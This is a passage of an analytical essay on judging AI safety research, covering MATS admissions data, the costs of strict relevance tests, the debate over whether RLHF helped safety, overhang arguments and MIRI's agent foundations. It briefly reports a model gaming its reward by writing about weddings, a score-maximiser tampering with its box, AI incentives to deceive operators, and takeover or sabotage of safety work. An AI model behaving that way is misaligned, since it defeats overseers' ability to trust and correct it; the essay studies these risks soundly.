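Everyone in the comparison had already got into a competitive programme, and this kind of selection can weaken a correlation. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives an example from the tenth cohort, when about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places. A combined score for research, technical and other skills predicted which applicants mentors would want with an AUC of 0.82 across the whole pool, but only 0.68 among applicants in the last stage, who had got there mostly because of that score. Selection may have had a similar effect on plan scores in earlier cohorts, if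 people who couldn't describe a threat at all rarely got in. Applicants to the tenth cohort also ranked AI risks, and MATS compared their rankings with a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors later shortlisted 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose rankings matched the reference best, and 3.8% of the fifth whose rankings matched it worst.

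Neither outcome measures how much a project reduces risk. The mentor rating averages scores for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single general impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation in these scores. An excellent engineer with an irrelevant project could score very well. The 2024 instructions also told participants to assume that their mentor would take the plan into account. If that continued, that alone would produce some correlation.

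Publication counts are a worse measure. The ninth cohort had only about six months to publish, and MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts 12 of 87 people with a paper. Even with more time, the counts would still mislead, because a participant who works backwards, finds that the project wouldn't help and abandons it in week five has used the test as intended but will probably publish less.

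Finally, everyone in the comparison wrote a plan. If writing one improved every project by the same amount, the exercise would be valuable even though the correlation between scores and outcomes would be zero. MATS could test this by randomly assigning half of a cohort to work backwards from a threat before choosing a project, while the other half chose as usual. Experienced readers who didn't know which half a project came from could then judge its relevance. Neither MATS nor a funder can set a pass mark from the numbers so far.

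### What a strict pass mark costs

Some invented numbers show what a pass mark has to balance. Suppose that 10 out of 100 proposed projects are useful. Running a project costs 1, a useful one is worth V, and a useless one is worth nothing. A lenient test of relevance passes 8 of the useful projects and 27 of the useless ones. A strict test passes 4 useful ones and, on average, 4.5 useless ones. The net values are

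lenient: 8V − 35
strict: 4V − 8.5
no test: 10V − 100.

The lenient test beats the strict one when 4V is greater than 26.5, which means that V is above about 6.6. Running everything beats the lenient test when 2V is greater than 65, or V is above 32.5. (If V is below about 2.1, even the strict test loses money, and it's best to run nothing.)

| Value of a useful project | Strict test | Lenient test | No test |
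|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.5 | 5 | −50 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 45 | 0 |
| 50 | 191.5 | 365 | 400 |

A funder could easily miss this, because the strict test produces a more impressive list. Nearly half of the projects that pass it are useful, compared with less than a quarter for the lenient test. The six useful projects that the strict test rejected don't appear in annual reports.

Projects also differ in value. MATS has said that the top one to five participants plausibly account for most of a cohort's impact. If one of the ten useful projects matters more than the other nine together, the strict test has a 60% chance of rejecting it and the lenient test has a 20% chance, assuming each test is equally likely to reject any of the ten.

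A strict test is much easier to justify when a funder can't run every project that passes. Suppose there are mentors for only eight projects. Choosing eight at random from those that pass the strict test yields 3.8 useful projects on average, compared with 1.8 under the lenient test and 0.8 with no test. The strict test is then the best choice, whatever a useful project is worth. MATS has been short of both money and mentors' time.

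All of this assumes a fairly good test. Suppose instead that plan scores predicted usefulness only as well as they predicted mentor ratings in the seventh cohort, which had the highest correlation of the three cohorts. If a funder accepted as many projects as under the strict test, the best-scoring plans would include fewer than two of the ten useful projects, instead of four. Running every project would then beat the strict test once V exceeded about 11, instead of about 15. The scores may predict usefulness better than this, but until somebody finds out, a high pass mark is hard to justify unless places are scarce.

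A plan takes five to eight hours, which is at most 2% of a ten-week programme of 40-hour weeks. Most of the harm from a strict test comes from rejecting good projects.

### When research gets cheaper

If running a project takes c units of resources instead of 1, the lenient test beats the strict one when V is above 6.6c, and running everything beats the lenient test when V is above 32.5c. Reducing the resources that research takes therefore favours more lenient tests. It makes less sense to spend a day arguing about whether an experiment is relevant if an AI agent can run it overnight.

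Some research is starting to need less human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up the company's own AI research, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the estimates. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

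These figures measure human time and leave out the cost of the agents. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so two days' use would equal the $4,800 monthly stipend that MATS participants received in winter 2023–24. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day. A large company may therefore be able to stop testing small experiments for relevance well before an independent researcher can.

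Somebody also has to check the results. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined usage data from Google's Gemini with a survey of more than 600 scientists. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk, and many wanted help verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. These are self-reported estimates from many fields, but there is no obvious reason AI safety would be an exception.

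Checking AI output seems to need people who know the subject. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. They asked it for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise.

Suppose that, in the invented example, doing the work accounts for 0.8 of a project's cost and checking it accounts for 0.2. If AI makes the work ten times cheaper and the cost of checking stays the same, the total falls from 1 to 0.28. Running every project then beats using the lenient test when V is above about 9, instead of 32.5. A funder who values a useful project at 10 would have chosen the lenient test before, but should now run all 100 projects.

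But that funder would also need people to check 100 results. If the checkers have time for only 20, and an unchecked result is worth nothing, running every project and checking 20 at random yields two useful results. The strict test yields four and passes only 8.5 projects, so the checkers have time to spare. The lenient test yields about 4.6. With so few checkers, running everything is the worst of the three policies instead of the best.

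It would be better to run the quick experiments first and apply the strict test to their results, before anyone spends a week checking them. In the data-poisoning example, agents might prepare the 20 datasets and search them overnight. If the small models appear to find no more than the filter does, the code needs only a quick check for obvious mistakes. If the models appear to find eight of the ten when the filter finds two, a specialist should look for errors. The specialist can then judge the project's relevance from both the plan and a provisional result, which is better evidence than the plan alone.

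Lower research costs may also attract weaker proposals. Suppose there are 1,000 projects instead of 100, only 20 of them are useful, and both tests keep the same error rates. The lenient test passes 16 useful projects and 294 useless ones, while the strict test passes 8 useful ones and 49 useless ones. Even at a cost of 0.28 per project, the lenient test is better only when V is above about 8.9, compared with 6.6 in the original example. The extra useless projects more than cancel the effect of the lower cost.

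A language model can now draft a threat model and a theory of change in minutes, with sensible assumptions and a list of failure modes. In 2024, this took a participant most of a day. A good plan is therefore weaker evidence that anyone worked backwards from a threat. MATS noted in its 2026 review of admissions that applications with signs of AI-written text were already faring worse, and it recommended a more explicit policy on AI use. For research plans, a grader could take ten minutes to ask which other safeguards the participant considered and why each would fail. Somebody who had chosen the project by working backwards from a threat would find these questions easy to answer.

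## Learning from human feedback and the dispute over whether it helped safety

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) shows that a research plan can start from a real threat, describe a mechanism and succeed technically, and people may still disagree years later about whether it made anyone safer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, and it became part of how companies train ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots.

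RLHF starts with people who see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a network that gives any answer a score r. The usual assumption is that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

so an answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

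The score only approximates what people like, so developers usually add a penalty that keeps the language model close to how it wrote before. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* describes what can happen when training optimizes a score too strongly. OpenAI rewarded one model for positive sentiment. The model learned to treat wedding parties as the most positive subject and wrote about one whatever the prompt.

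### A first step towards supervising stronger systems

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, before he described his method of telling failure stories. In 2016 he had argued that people might build human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that aligning such a system was a natural priority for research. In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2026), a retrospective on Christiano's essay of the same name, Morgan S says the essay shaped the field's standard way of thinking, "even if people forgot the original arguments".

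Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, sets out his reasons for the later work. In outline, they form a chain:

1. The simplest plausible way to align a powerful AI is to have people judge its actions and train it to produce the ones they rate highly.
2. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers thought that human judgements were too expensive for this. A working system would show that they weren't.
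3. Researchers could then study the deeper problems on real models. People can't foresee every consequence of an action, and an AI may behave well until it is too late to correct it.
4. They would develop better methods, such as debate and iterated amplification, in which AI systems help people judge. These also learn from expensive human judgements, so they need the same technical ingredients.
5. Developers would use the better methods to supervise systems that people can't easily judge alone.

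Christiano describes a real mechanism, and he says that most of the benefits of RLHF aren't real if the whole approach in step 1 can't work. He also rejects any vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure.

RLHF delivers only step 2, which went surprisingly well. Step 4 was much slower. Christiano had planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and an early form of amplification around the end of that year, and says both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. He had also expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. In the comments he calls this the big miscalculation and bases on it the argument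 against his work's impact that he finds most compelling: since the follow-up methods hardly worked on GPT-3, safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on ideas suited to small models.

Richard Ngo is harsher in *What just happened?* (2026), writing that, to a first approximation, the "next thing" after RLHF never came. He argues that Anthropic, for example, handed more and more of the checking to AI systems instead of designing principled ways for people to do it.

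Step 3 has done better. A follow-up paper on summarising text measured how far training can push a reward model's score before the summaries get worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field who thinks poorly of most alignment research, was pleased that the researchers had foreseen this breakdown and measured it. When a commenter pointed this out, Ngo called it a surprising data point. He said it might move him from thinking the work had predictably gone wrong to thinking it was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

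### What RLHF did for chatbots

The case that RLHF did harm also has a mechanism. RLHF made language models pleasant enough to sell, sales attracted investment, and investment brings dangerous systems sooner. People disagree mainly about how much of this would have happened anyway.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano thought it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and had made it easy for many people to try, and that people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would soon have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that a chatbot trained to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect as ChatGPT.

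The available comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF well. OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large. Ngo cited this result against Christiano. Beth Barnes pointed out that the small model had been trained on the preferences of the same group of people who then judged it, and Ngo accepted that correcting for this might greatly reduce its advantage. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, known as Sydney, which was apparently trained without RLHF and was often hostile to users. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

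Christiano and Habryka also tried to estimate the harm. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, out of a total of $200–500 billion a year. Christiano could accept that figure, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. By his estimates, RLHF brought powerful AI closer by a month or two, without allowing for other people inventing it. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

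These estimates are wild guesses, as Christiano says of his own, but two people on opposite sides of the dispute came within a factor of about ten of each other. Neither gave a comparable figure for the benefits, such as how many weeks of delay it is worth to have studied a reward model's failures in 2020 instead of 2022. Without one, agreeing on the harm doesn't settle whether the work was good on balance.

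Another commenter argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF made no difference if companies would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected both conclusions. He argued that most research only makes things happen sooner or in a different way, which can matter a lot, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits before calling the overall effect negative.

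His logic is right, but it requires measuring benefits and harms against the same baseline. If another group would have developed RLHF two years later, then anyone who credits Christiano's team with two extra years of safety research must also hold it responsible for two extra years of commercial use. A commenter on Ngo's post called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to treat the good effects of a speed-up as your own doing and the bad ones as inevitable. Critics likewise can't blame RLHF for the whole chatbot boom and then dismiss its safety benefits as something others would have produced.

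### Why stories about impact are easy to invent

Ngo thinks he can't reason about large-scale consequences reliably enough to know whether speeding up AI was bad for the world. He objects that other people can't either, but have relied on such reasoning anyway. There are so many ways the future could go, and the past could have gone, that a researcher can nearly always find one in which their own project helps.

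One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web and became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The safety argument was roughly that a model would be more honest if it could look things up. A commenter who had been at OpenAI recalled telling everyone involved that this was obviously not a good theory of impact. Like "the probe catches it", the argument leaves out why better sources would stop a model from deliberately misleading people.

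Ngo also suggests counting the steps between a project and the problem it is supposed to help with. Some work aims directly at the hard parts of alignment. RLHF was meant to make more of that work possible, and building larger language models was meant to give people something to do RLHF on. Each extra step can fail, and makes it harder to tell a safety project from any other project that would use the same models. *Safetywashing* (2024) took up the concern behind the capability questions on x-risk sheets. One of its co-authors replied that about half of the safety benchmarks they had tested were highly correlated with general capabilities, including benchmarks for alignment with human preferences.

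Sam Marks, who now leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check), defended starting with the simple method. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had worked, they couldn't have told whether the debating helped or whether the model had just benefited from human judgements, as it would have under RLHF. He also argued that successful alignment research will almost inevitably make AI more profitable, because many of the faults that customers notice are alignment faults, so one would expect an acceleration whether the research was good or bad on balance. Marks said he would reconsider his career if somebody showed that work like his had made things worse overall, but he thought Ngo had described the downsides and assumed that the benefits were close to zero. Ngo answered that the comparison Marks wanted depends on counterfactuals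 that nobody can reliably evaluate.

That answer is consistent, but it limits what Ngo can conclude. He uses *pessimization* to mean a group bringing about the opposite of its stated goal, and a commenter objected that the word should mean doing worse than if the group had done nothing. Ngo's examples mostly show safety researchers doing worse than if they had avoided all work on capabilities. An earlier reply to the concept, *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, argues that ordinary causes of failure explain most cases and are more useful to think about. Ngo has good evidence that the claims were easy to make and hard to check, but whether the research did net harm remains open.

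### The overhang argument

An *overhang* is an unused stock of something AI progress needs, such as chips, which allows a sudden jump once people start using it. The idea goes back at least to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. People have since used it to argue for making progress now, so that less is left for a dangerous jump later.

Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would underestimate language models for longer, and progress would be slower for a while and then catch up abruptly. He would also prefer that training a transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to rise suddenly. He assumed that most effective safety research will happen once people have systems that are close to dangerous. He concluded that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing AI down, not that speeding it up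 is good in itself.

A commenter defending the argument under Ngo's post said more precisely that what matters is how fast AI improves at a given level of capability, regardless of the date. The critical period here is the time between the first nearly dangerous systems and the first truly dangerous ones.

| | Critical period begins | Critical period ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pushes early | Start of year 7 | Start of year 8 | 12 months |
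| Early push, same supply of chips | Start of year 6 | Start of year 8 | 24 months |
| Early push, and investors pay for more chips | Start of year 6 | Start of year 7 | 12 months |

If the supply of chips is fixed, an early push uses up the spare ones, and developers have to wait for more during the critical period. Safety researchers gain a year with nearly dangerous systems, and dangerous ones arrive no sooner. If the early push also persuades investors to pay for more chips, everything happens a year earlier and safety researchers gain no time. The same commenter conceded that impressive demonstrations could undermine the argument in this way.

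Spending has risen. Ngo notes that investment in AI accounted for 39% of real growth in US GDP in the first nine months of 2025. Five technology companies now spend more on capital than the world invests in oil and natural gas production. This seems to match the last row of the table. But another commenter replied that the supply of chips would have accelerated whenever the race started, and faster if it had started later. If so, the first row would be wrong. Perhaps the critical period would have lasted only six months without the early push, in which case 12 months is an improvement.

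Nobody can observe the first row. If the critical period turns out to be long, people who pushed early can take credit, and if it is short, they can say it would otherwise have been shorter. Ngo calls the argument unfalsifiable because somebody can always construct an alternative history worse than what happened.

The argument also depends on something remaining scarce, and advocates can change their minds about what that is. One group speeds up algorithms, assuming that chips will limit progress, while another helps finance chips, assuming that algorithms will. Either could be right if it acted alone, but together they remove both limits. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is whatever safety researchers haven't yet found a reason to accelerate. To guard against it, he recommends acting as if you were deciding for a much wider range of people than yourself.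 A group that did this would have to consider what happens if everyone convinced by the argument acts on it.

Versions of the argument that name the scarce input are easier to attack. Many safety researchers now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. Ngo doesn't expect one, but argues that anyone who does can no longer justify past work by saying that it used up spare hardware. A commenter answered that such a process would still run more slowly on fewer chips. That is correct, but it supports the past work only if the early push left the world with fewer chips when the process begins. Another commenter expected the software feedback loop to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware investment, so the attempts to use up spare chips would be about as badly timed as possible.

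Some people changed their minds about the overhang arguments. Marks thought they looked bad or half-baked in retrospect. Another commenter, who had once found them extremely convincing, now doubted that four more years of improvement in chips would have made a delayed boom in language models much faster. So evidence can weaken the argument for a particular input over a particular period, but not the general claim that some later jump would have been worse. People usually make the general claim when they say that a project "reduces the overhang".

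### Stating the beliefs behind a decision

Ngo's remedy is for people who make complicated decisions about impact to state publicly which beliefs those decisions rest on. They should also say when events disprove one of those beliefs, or when they come to rely on a different one. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because a joint statement tends to leave nobody accountable. For example, if a company's leader says publicly that it intends not to advance the frontier of AI, employees and outsiders can respond if it starts to do so.

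This is close to stating an irrelevance finding in advance. But an irrelevance finding is a result of the research itself, while the beliefs Ngo has in mind can also be about other people, such as what competitors would do and where investors would put their money. They can therefore cover harm, which irrelevance findings rarely do. Ngo also doesn't ask for a measurement, a threshold or a date, so a researcher could satisfy his rule by writing "I think this will reduce the overhang" and never have to admit it was wrong.

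The two work better together. A researcher joining an RLHF project in 2018 could have written:

"I expect debate to beat plain RLHF on language models by the end of 2019, and I expect RLHF to add little to the money going into AI. If debate hasn't worked by then, or if a company builds a major product around RLHF, I will say so and explain why I am continuing or stopping."

On Christiano's account, the expectation about debate would not have been met by 2020. The researcher might still have had good reasons to continue, but would have had to give them then, when changing plans could have made a difference. The release of ChatGPT would have prompted a review of the sentence about money.

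A written record also prevents arguments about who believed what. Habryka recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that before ChatGPT Christiano had said RLHF was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, because otherwise people focused on capabilities would already have been working on it. Christiano said his position had been that somebody would do RLHF sooner or later, and that doing it early was valuable for getting started on the next thing. These accounts are compatible, but the exchange doesn't show how much the commercial prediction mattered at the time.

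Even the claim that somebody else would have developed RLHF can be tied to a testable prediction. Habryka said he would be more persuaded if organisations without close ties to Christiano had RLHF teams, and that the only other lab with its own version, Anthropic, had substantially the same people. Christiano could have predicted in 2019 that an unconnected company would have a working version by a certain date. A failed prediction wouldn't have proved that RLHF depended on him, but it would have weakened the claim that it was inevitable.

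Marks described his plan as developing a series of AI systems, each of which helps make the next one safe. When Ngo asked for something more concrete, Marks listed three conditions: no system in the series may take over, none may sabotage the safety work, and each must be capable enough to help. Ngo objected that the first condition gives no warning, since a developer can believe it holds until a system takes over. He proposed watching whether AI systems gain more power for themselves than people gain by using them, although he admitted that it is hard to say what counts as control. Ngo's condition is harder to measure, but people could see it fail while they are still able to act.

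Publishing a belief can also do harm if it contains a useful idea. One research group said that in early 2023 it discussed how language models might improve if they had somewhere to write down their thoughts, saw that this would advance capabilities, and published nothing. It got almost no credit for that. A commenter suggested posting a cryptographic hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the text it was computed from but can later prove that the text existed. Someone pointed out in reply that proving you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, though two sentences would be enough for a prediction like the one about debate.

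Ngo would go further and have the community treat appeals to hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, with exceptions for people who have shown a lot of integrity. A commenter replied that reasoning about counterfactuals is hard but has no good substitute, and that such a strict norm would rule out too many strategies that might work. The exception is also a problem, because a person's integrity is harder to check than a dated prediction. It seems better to give such an appeal little weight until the person making it ties it to a belief that could turn out to be wrong, and then judge it by that belief.

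As an example, Ngo offers his own view that research is robustly valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the people doing it have high integrity. This view is part of his defence of curiosity-driven science. Readers can check whether he keeps to this standard, and he says that keeping to it should earn their trust. He doesn't say what would show the standard itself to be wrong.

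## Agent foundations and research defended without a planned use

In a December 2025 discussion, Ngo wrote that only about two parts of AI safety seem robustly good to him, mechanistic interpretability and *agent foundations*. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents, goals and reasoning are. Its researchers produce definitions and theorems instead of tools, and they often decline to say which AI system their work would make safer. Most of their papers would probably fail all four tests.

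Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. According to *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, the challenge with the most questions to work on now is designing an agent that reliably pursues its objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. The agenda also covers agents that tolerate human error, because smarter-than-human systems would have incentives to deceive their operators by default.

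One problem in the field is *logical uncertainty*, which is being unsure of something that already follows from what you know. For example, ordinary probability theory gives "the 10³⁰th digit of π is 7" a probability of 0 or 1, since the definition of π settles the matter. A sensible person who can't compute the digit would say 1/10, and nobody had a good general account of why that is right. Another problem, called *tiling agents*, is how an AI that builds a successor can be sure that the successor and the successor's own successor will behave as intended.

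### Diamonds and a computer the size of Jupiter

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, explains how the institute chose its problems. It asked what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", then kept the problems that were tractable (mathematicians could make progress on them now), uncrowded (ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve them) and critical (nobody could safely leave them to a machine).

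Suppose you want a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Soares argues that you wouldn't know what program to write, even though the goal is very simple and you have ample computing power.

People do know, in principle, how to get high scores out of a box that hands out scores. The program treats every possible computer program h, up to some length, as a guess about how the box works. It throws out the guesses that don't fit what it has seen so far. Then it picks the action a with the largest value of

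Σ 2^(−length of h) × (score that h predicts for a),

so that simpler guesses count for more. This would take an absurd amount of computation, but it would work if the box were indestructible. Otherwise the best plan would very likely be to open the box and set it to give the highest score for ever.

The program receives no score for diamond, so it would have to look inside each of its guesses about the world, find the carbon atoms and count the ones bonded to four others. But each guess is itself an arbitrary program, with no label on the part that represents carbon. Even if somebody added labels, they might stop working when the AI replaced its theory of atoms with one about protons, neutrons and electrons. Christiano ran into much the same difficulty when his imaginary AI simulated the world atom by atom, without using the concept of a person. So at least one of MIRI's problems fits into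 a failure story, although Soares doesn't tell one.

Soares explains why he doesn't expect testing to be enough. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an automated search to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillating signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, ignoring the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. If the researchers had tested designs on a simulated board, they would probably have left radio waves out of the simulation and never noticed the problem. Soares expects a far more capable search to find many more such solutions, so he wants people to understand how the search works before they run it.

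Soares's main evidence that theory can come first is historical. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing machine had to be a hoax, partly because no move in chess follows by necessity from the one before. The machine was a hoax, but Poe's argument was wrong. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a computer with unlimited time could play perfect chess. Practical programs use shortcuts, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, took another 46 years. Someone who knew only what Poe knew would not have been ready to start writing a chess program. Soares also cites Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out what computers can do before anybody had built a modern one, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its foundations.

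### Cannonballs in orbit

*The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI, takes place in a world that has aircraft but no calculus or Newtonian physics. Beth's institute worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there. Her colleagues are studying how fast an ideal cannon on a perfectly round, airless planet would have to fire a ball for it to circle the planet forever. Alfonso can't see why, since nobody plans to fire spacecraft out of cannons and pilots will steer anyway. Beth answers several times that he is drawing "much too direct of a line" from the mathematics to future rocket designs.

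She defends working on the cannonball problem by arguing that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find it easy. Nobody can solve it, so she concludes that nobody is ready for the Moon, and that solving it might bring people a little closer to being ready. She also admits that it might not teach them anything fundamental, because it is hard to know in advance which questions are important.

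Beth also has a complaint that supporters of the four tests should recognise. Some designers show her enormous flowcharts of gears and rudders, and when she explains why a rocket like theirs could miss, they reply that theirs won't. Their designs are too vague for anyone to prove wrong. She wants designs precise enough that one person can claim a design does one thing in a given situation and another can show that it does something else. She asks for this precision in the research, not in the account of what the research is for.

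### Whether either argument could replace the tests

Soares's question can reveal gaps in knowledge, but not all gaps matter for safety. For example, nobody could program the Jupiter-sized computer to write the funniest possible joke either, but his third filter excludes that problem because people could safely leave it to a machine. A relevance claim for agent foundations therefore depends mostly on whether a problem is "critical", which has to be argued separately for each problem. For the diamond problem, one might argue that if an AI can't identify diamond after its model of physics changes, it could also fail to recognize a person.

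The filter is also harder to pass than it looks. Nobody has to trust a machine that supplies a proof if a computer can check the proof line by line. But people would still have to choose the definitions, which is the hardest part of agent foundations to hand over to a machine, because a flawless proof about the wrong notion of "goal" would not protect anyone.

Beth's argument also has a gap. Failing at the simple problem shows that you aren't ready for the hard one, but it doesn't follow that solving the simple problem brings you closer. Somebody who can't sew on a button isn't ready to perform heart surgery, but practising on buttons teaches you little about hearts. The starting assumption may also be false, since engineers often build things that work before anyone has the theory. Soares himself says that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without a formal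 understanding of probability.

The dialogue is persuasive largely because readers know that calculus and Newtonian mechanics did help people reach the Moon. Beth could have said nearly all the same lines about a theory that turned out to be useless. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that Newtonian mechanics was useful for this but not sufficient, and that many other problems remained. Another important difference between rockets and advanced AI is that people can launch a rocket, watch it miss and try again.

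Still, the two pieces contain the parts of a usable test. A foundational researcher could state a simplified problem that nobody can solve, argue that anyone able to make advanced AI safe would find it easy, and say which harder problem a solution should let researchers tackle next. Beth does the last of these when Alfonso asks what good her mathematics would do. She hopes to describe slightly more realistic trajectories, with curves instead of straight lines.

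A critic could then show that the claim is wrong by solving the simple problem and finding that the harder one is no easier, or by building systems that do the full task reliably while the simple problem remains open. Neither would require the researcher to name a product or a date. But this test can't distinguish progress towards safety from progress towards more capable AI, so it would also need a question about harm.

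Outsiders have found it difficult to write down a fuller case for this research. Staff at a large foundation spent more than 100 hours trying. They talked to MIRI and drafted several detailed arguments, but these didn't seem to capture MIRI's views and didn't persuade the staff. They fell back on a simple argument, that nobody has a satisfying explanation of how an AI should reason and that it is important to know what we are doing. That is a decent reason for some basic research, but it applies equally to many other projects.

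According to *What just happened?*, neither piece suggests that the goal of advancing alignment faster than capabilities did much to guide MIRI's work. That seems partly right, but the "uncrowded" filter does depend on whether capabilities researchers would do the work anyway, and the "critical" filter depends on the work's consequences. As Ngo understands it, MIRI once hoped to build an aligned AI itself, from its own theory. He now hopes instead to use an understanding of intelligence to align the neural networks that companies are building anyway.

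These are two theories of change for the same theorems. The first became much less plausible once companies with enormous budgets were building AI from neural networks. The second depends on whether definitions of goals and agents apply to such networks at all. Soares had expected the work to be useful for any kind of AI, so he could have kept the same justification throughout. Researchers who write down even a tentative use for their work at least have a chance to notice when that use no longer applies.

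### Newton, Darwin and the missing theory of change

Ngo's case against the tests goes beyond agent foundations. Commenting in 2023 on Charbel-Raphaël's critique of interpretability, he argued that asking for a theory of impact is the wrong way to reason about new science, because major breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. He compared it to listing the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or to Galileo justifying astronomy by its practical use. He thought alignment researchers do too much backchaining from goals, and most machine learning researchers too little.

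He returned to the argument in December 2025, in a comment on the Google DeepMind team's account of its pragmatic approach. This time he argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. He added that it would have been even worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. He called this a provocative version of his claim that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs.

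Galileo did name practical uses for his work. He presented his telescope to the Venetian government as a way to spot ships early, and he tried to sell Spain a method of finding longitude from the moons of Jupiter. Neither was the main benefit of his astronomy, so the example supports a weaker version of Ngo's point, that people can often name a use for their research but it may not be the important one. Newton spent many years on alchemy with the same curiosity and ability he brought to physics, but it led to nothing comparable. A rule that exempts research because nobody can foresee its uses would have exempted his alchemy too.

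Charbel-Raphaël replied that Ngo's argument proves too much, since people still have to choose between research directions and can only do so by arguing about each one. He later conceded, in a review of his own post, that understanding how models work has value he had dismissed.

Ngo said he would instead look for deep problems that show fascinating phenomena, especially where researchers get rapid feedback from reality. Interpretability meets this standard far better than agent foundations, where the quickest feedback is usually whether a proof is valid. He has since suggested two other signs that an approach is scientific. The approach could help us understand something fundamental about intelligence, and if it works, we will know in advance that it does.

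The same discussion included an example of people judging basic research without asking about its use. One commenter thought researchers who want a principled understanding of deep learning should work on theories such as the *neural tangent kernel*, a mathematical description of very wide networks. Others brought up the network that had learned to represent an Othello board, one of the more striking findings about real networks, which the theory can't explain. According to the theory, what individual neurons respond to hardly changes during training. A neuron that detects the state of an Othello board would be extremely rare at the start, so the network shouldn't end up with one. The commenter still wanted to use the theory as a baseline, to find out where real networks depart from it. Both sides treated the failed prediction as a reason to revise their plans, and a finding of irrelevance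 is meant to prompt that kind of revision.

### The replies to Ngo

Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work, so anyone who thinks such work can succeed should generally favour it. His examples in AI safety included reading models' written reasoning and having AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. He added that "incremental", as the two of them were using it, covers much of what most people call science.

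Ngo thinks incremental work can reduce the risk, but only if we get lucky in a way he would rather not rely on, and that it can easily do harm. He did not claim that everyone will die unless somebody works out intelligence from first principles. Shah thought that any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he regards incremental safety work as clearly positive on average. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment will be and how well people can predict the effects of ordinary engineering. The history of Newton and Darwin provides little evidence on either question.

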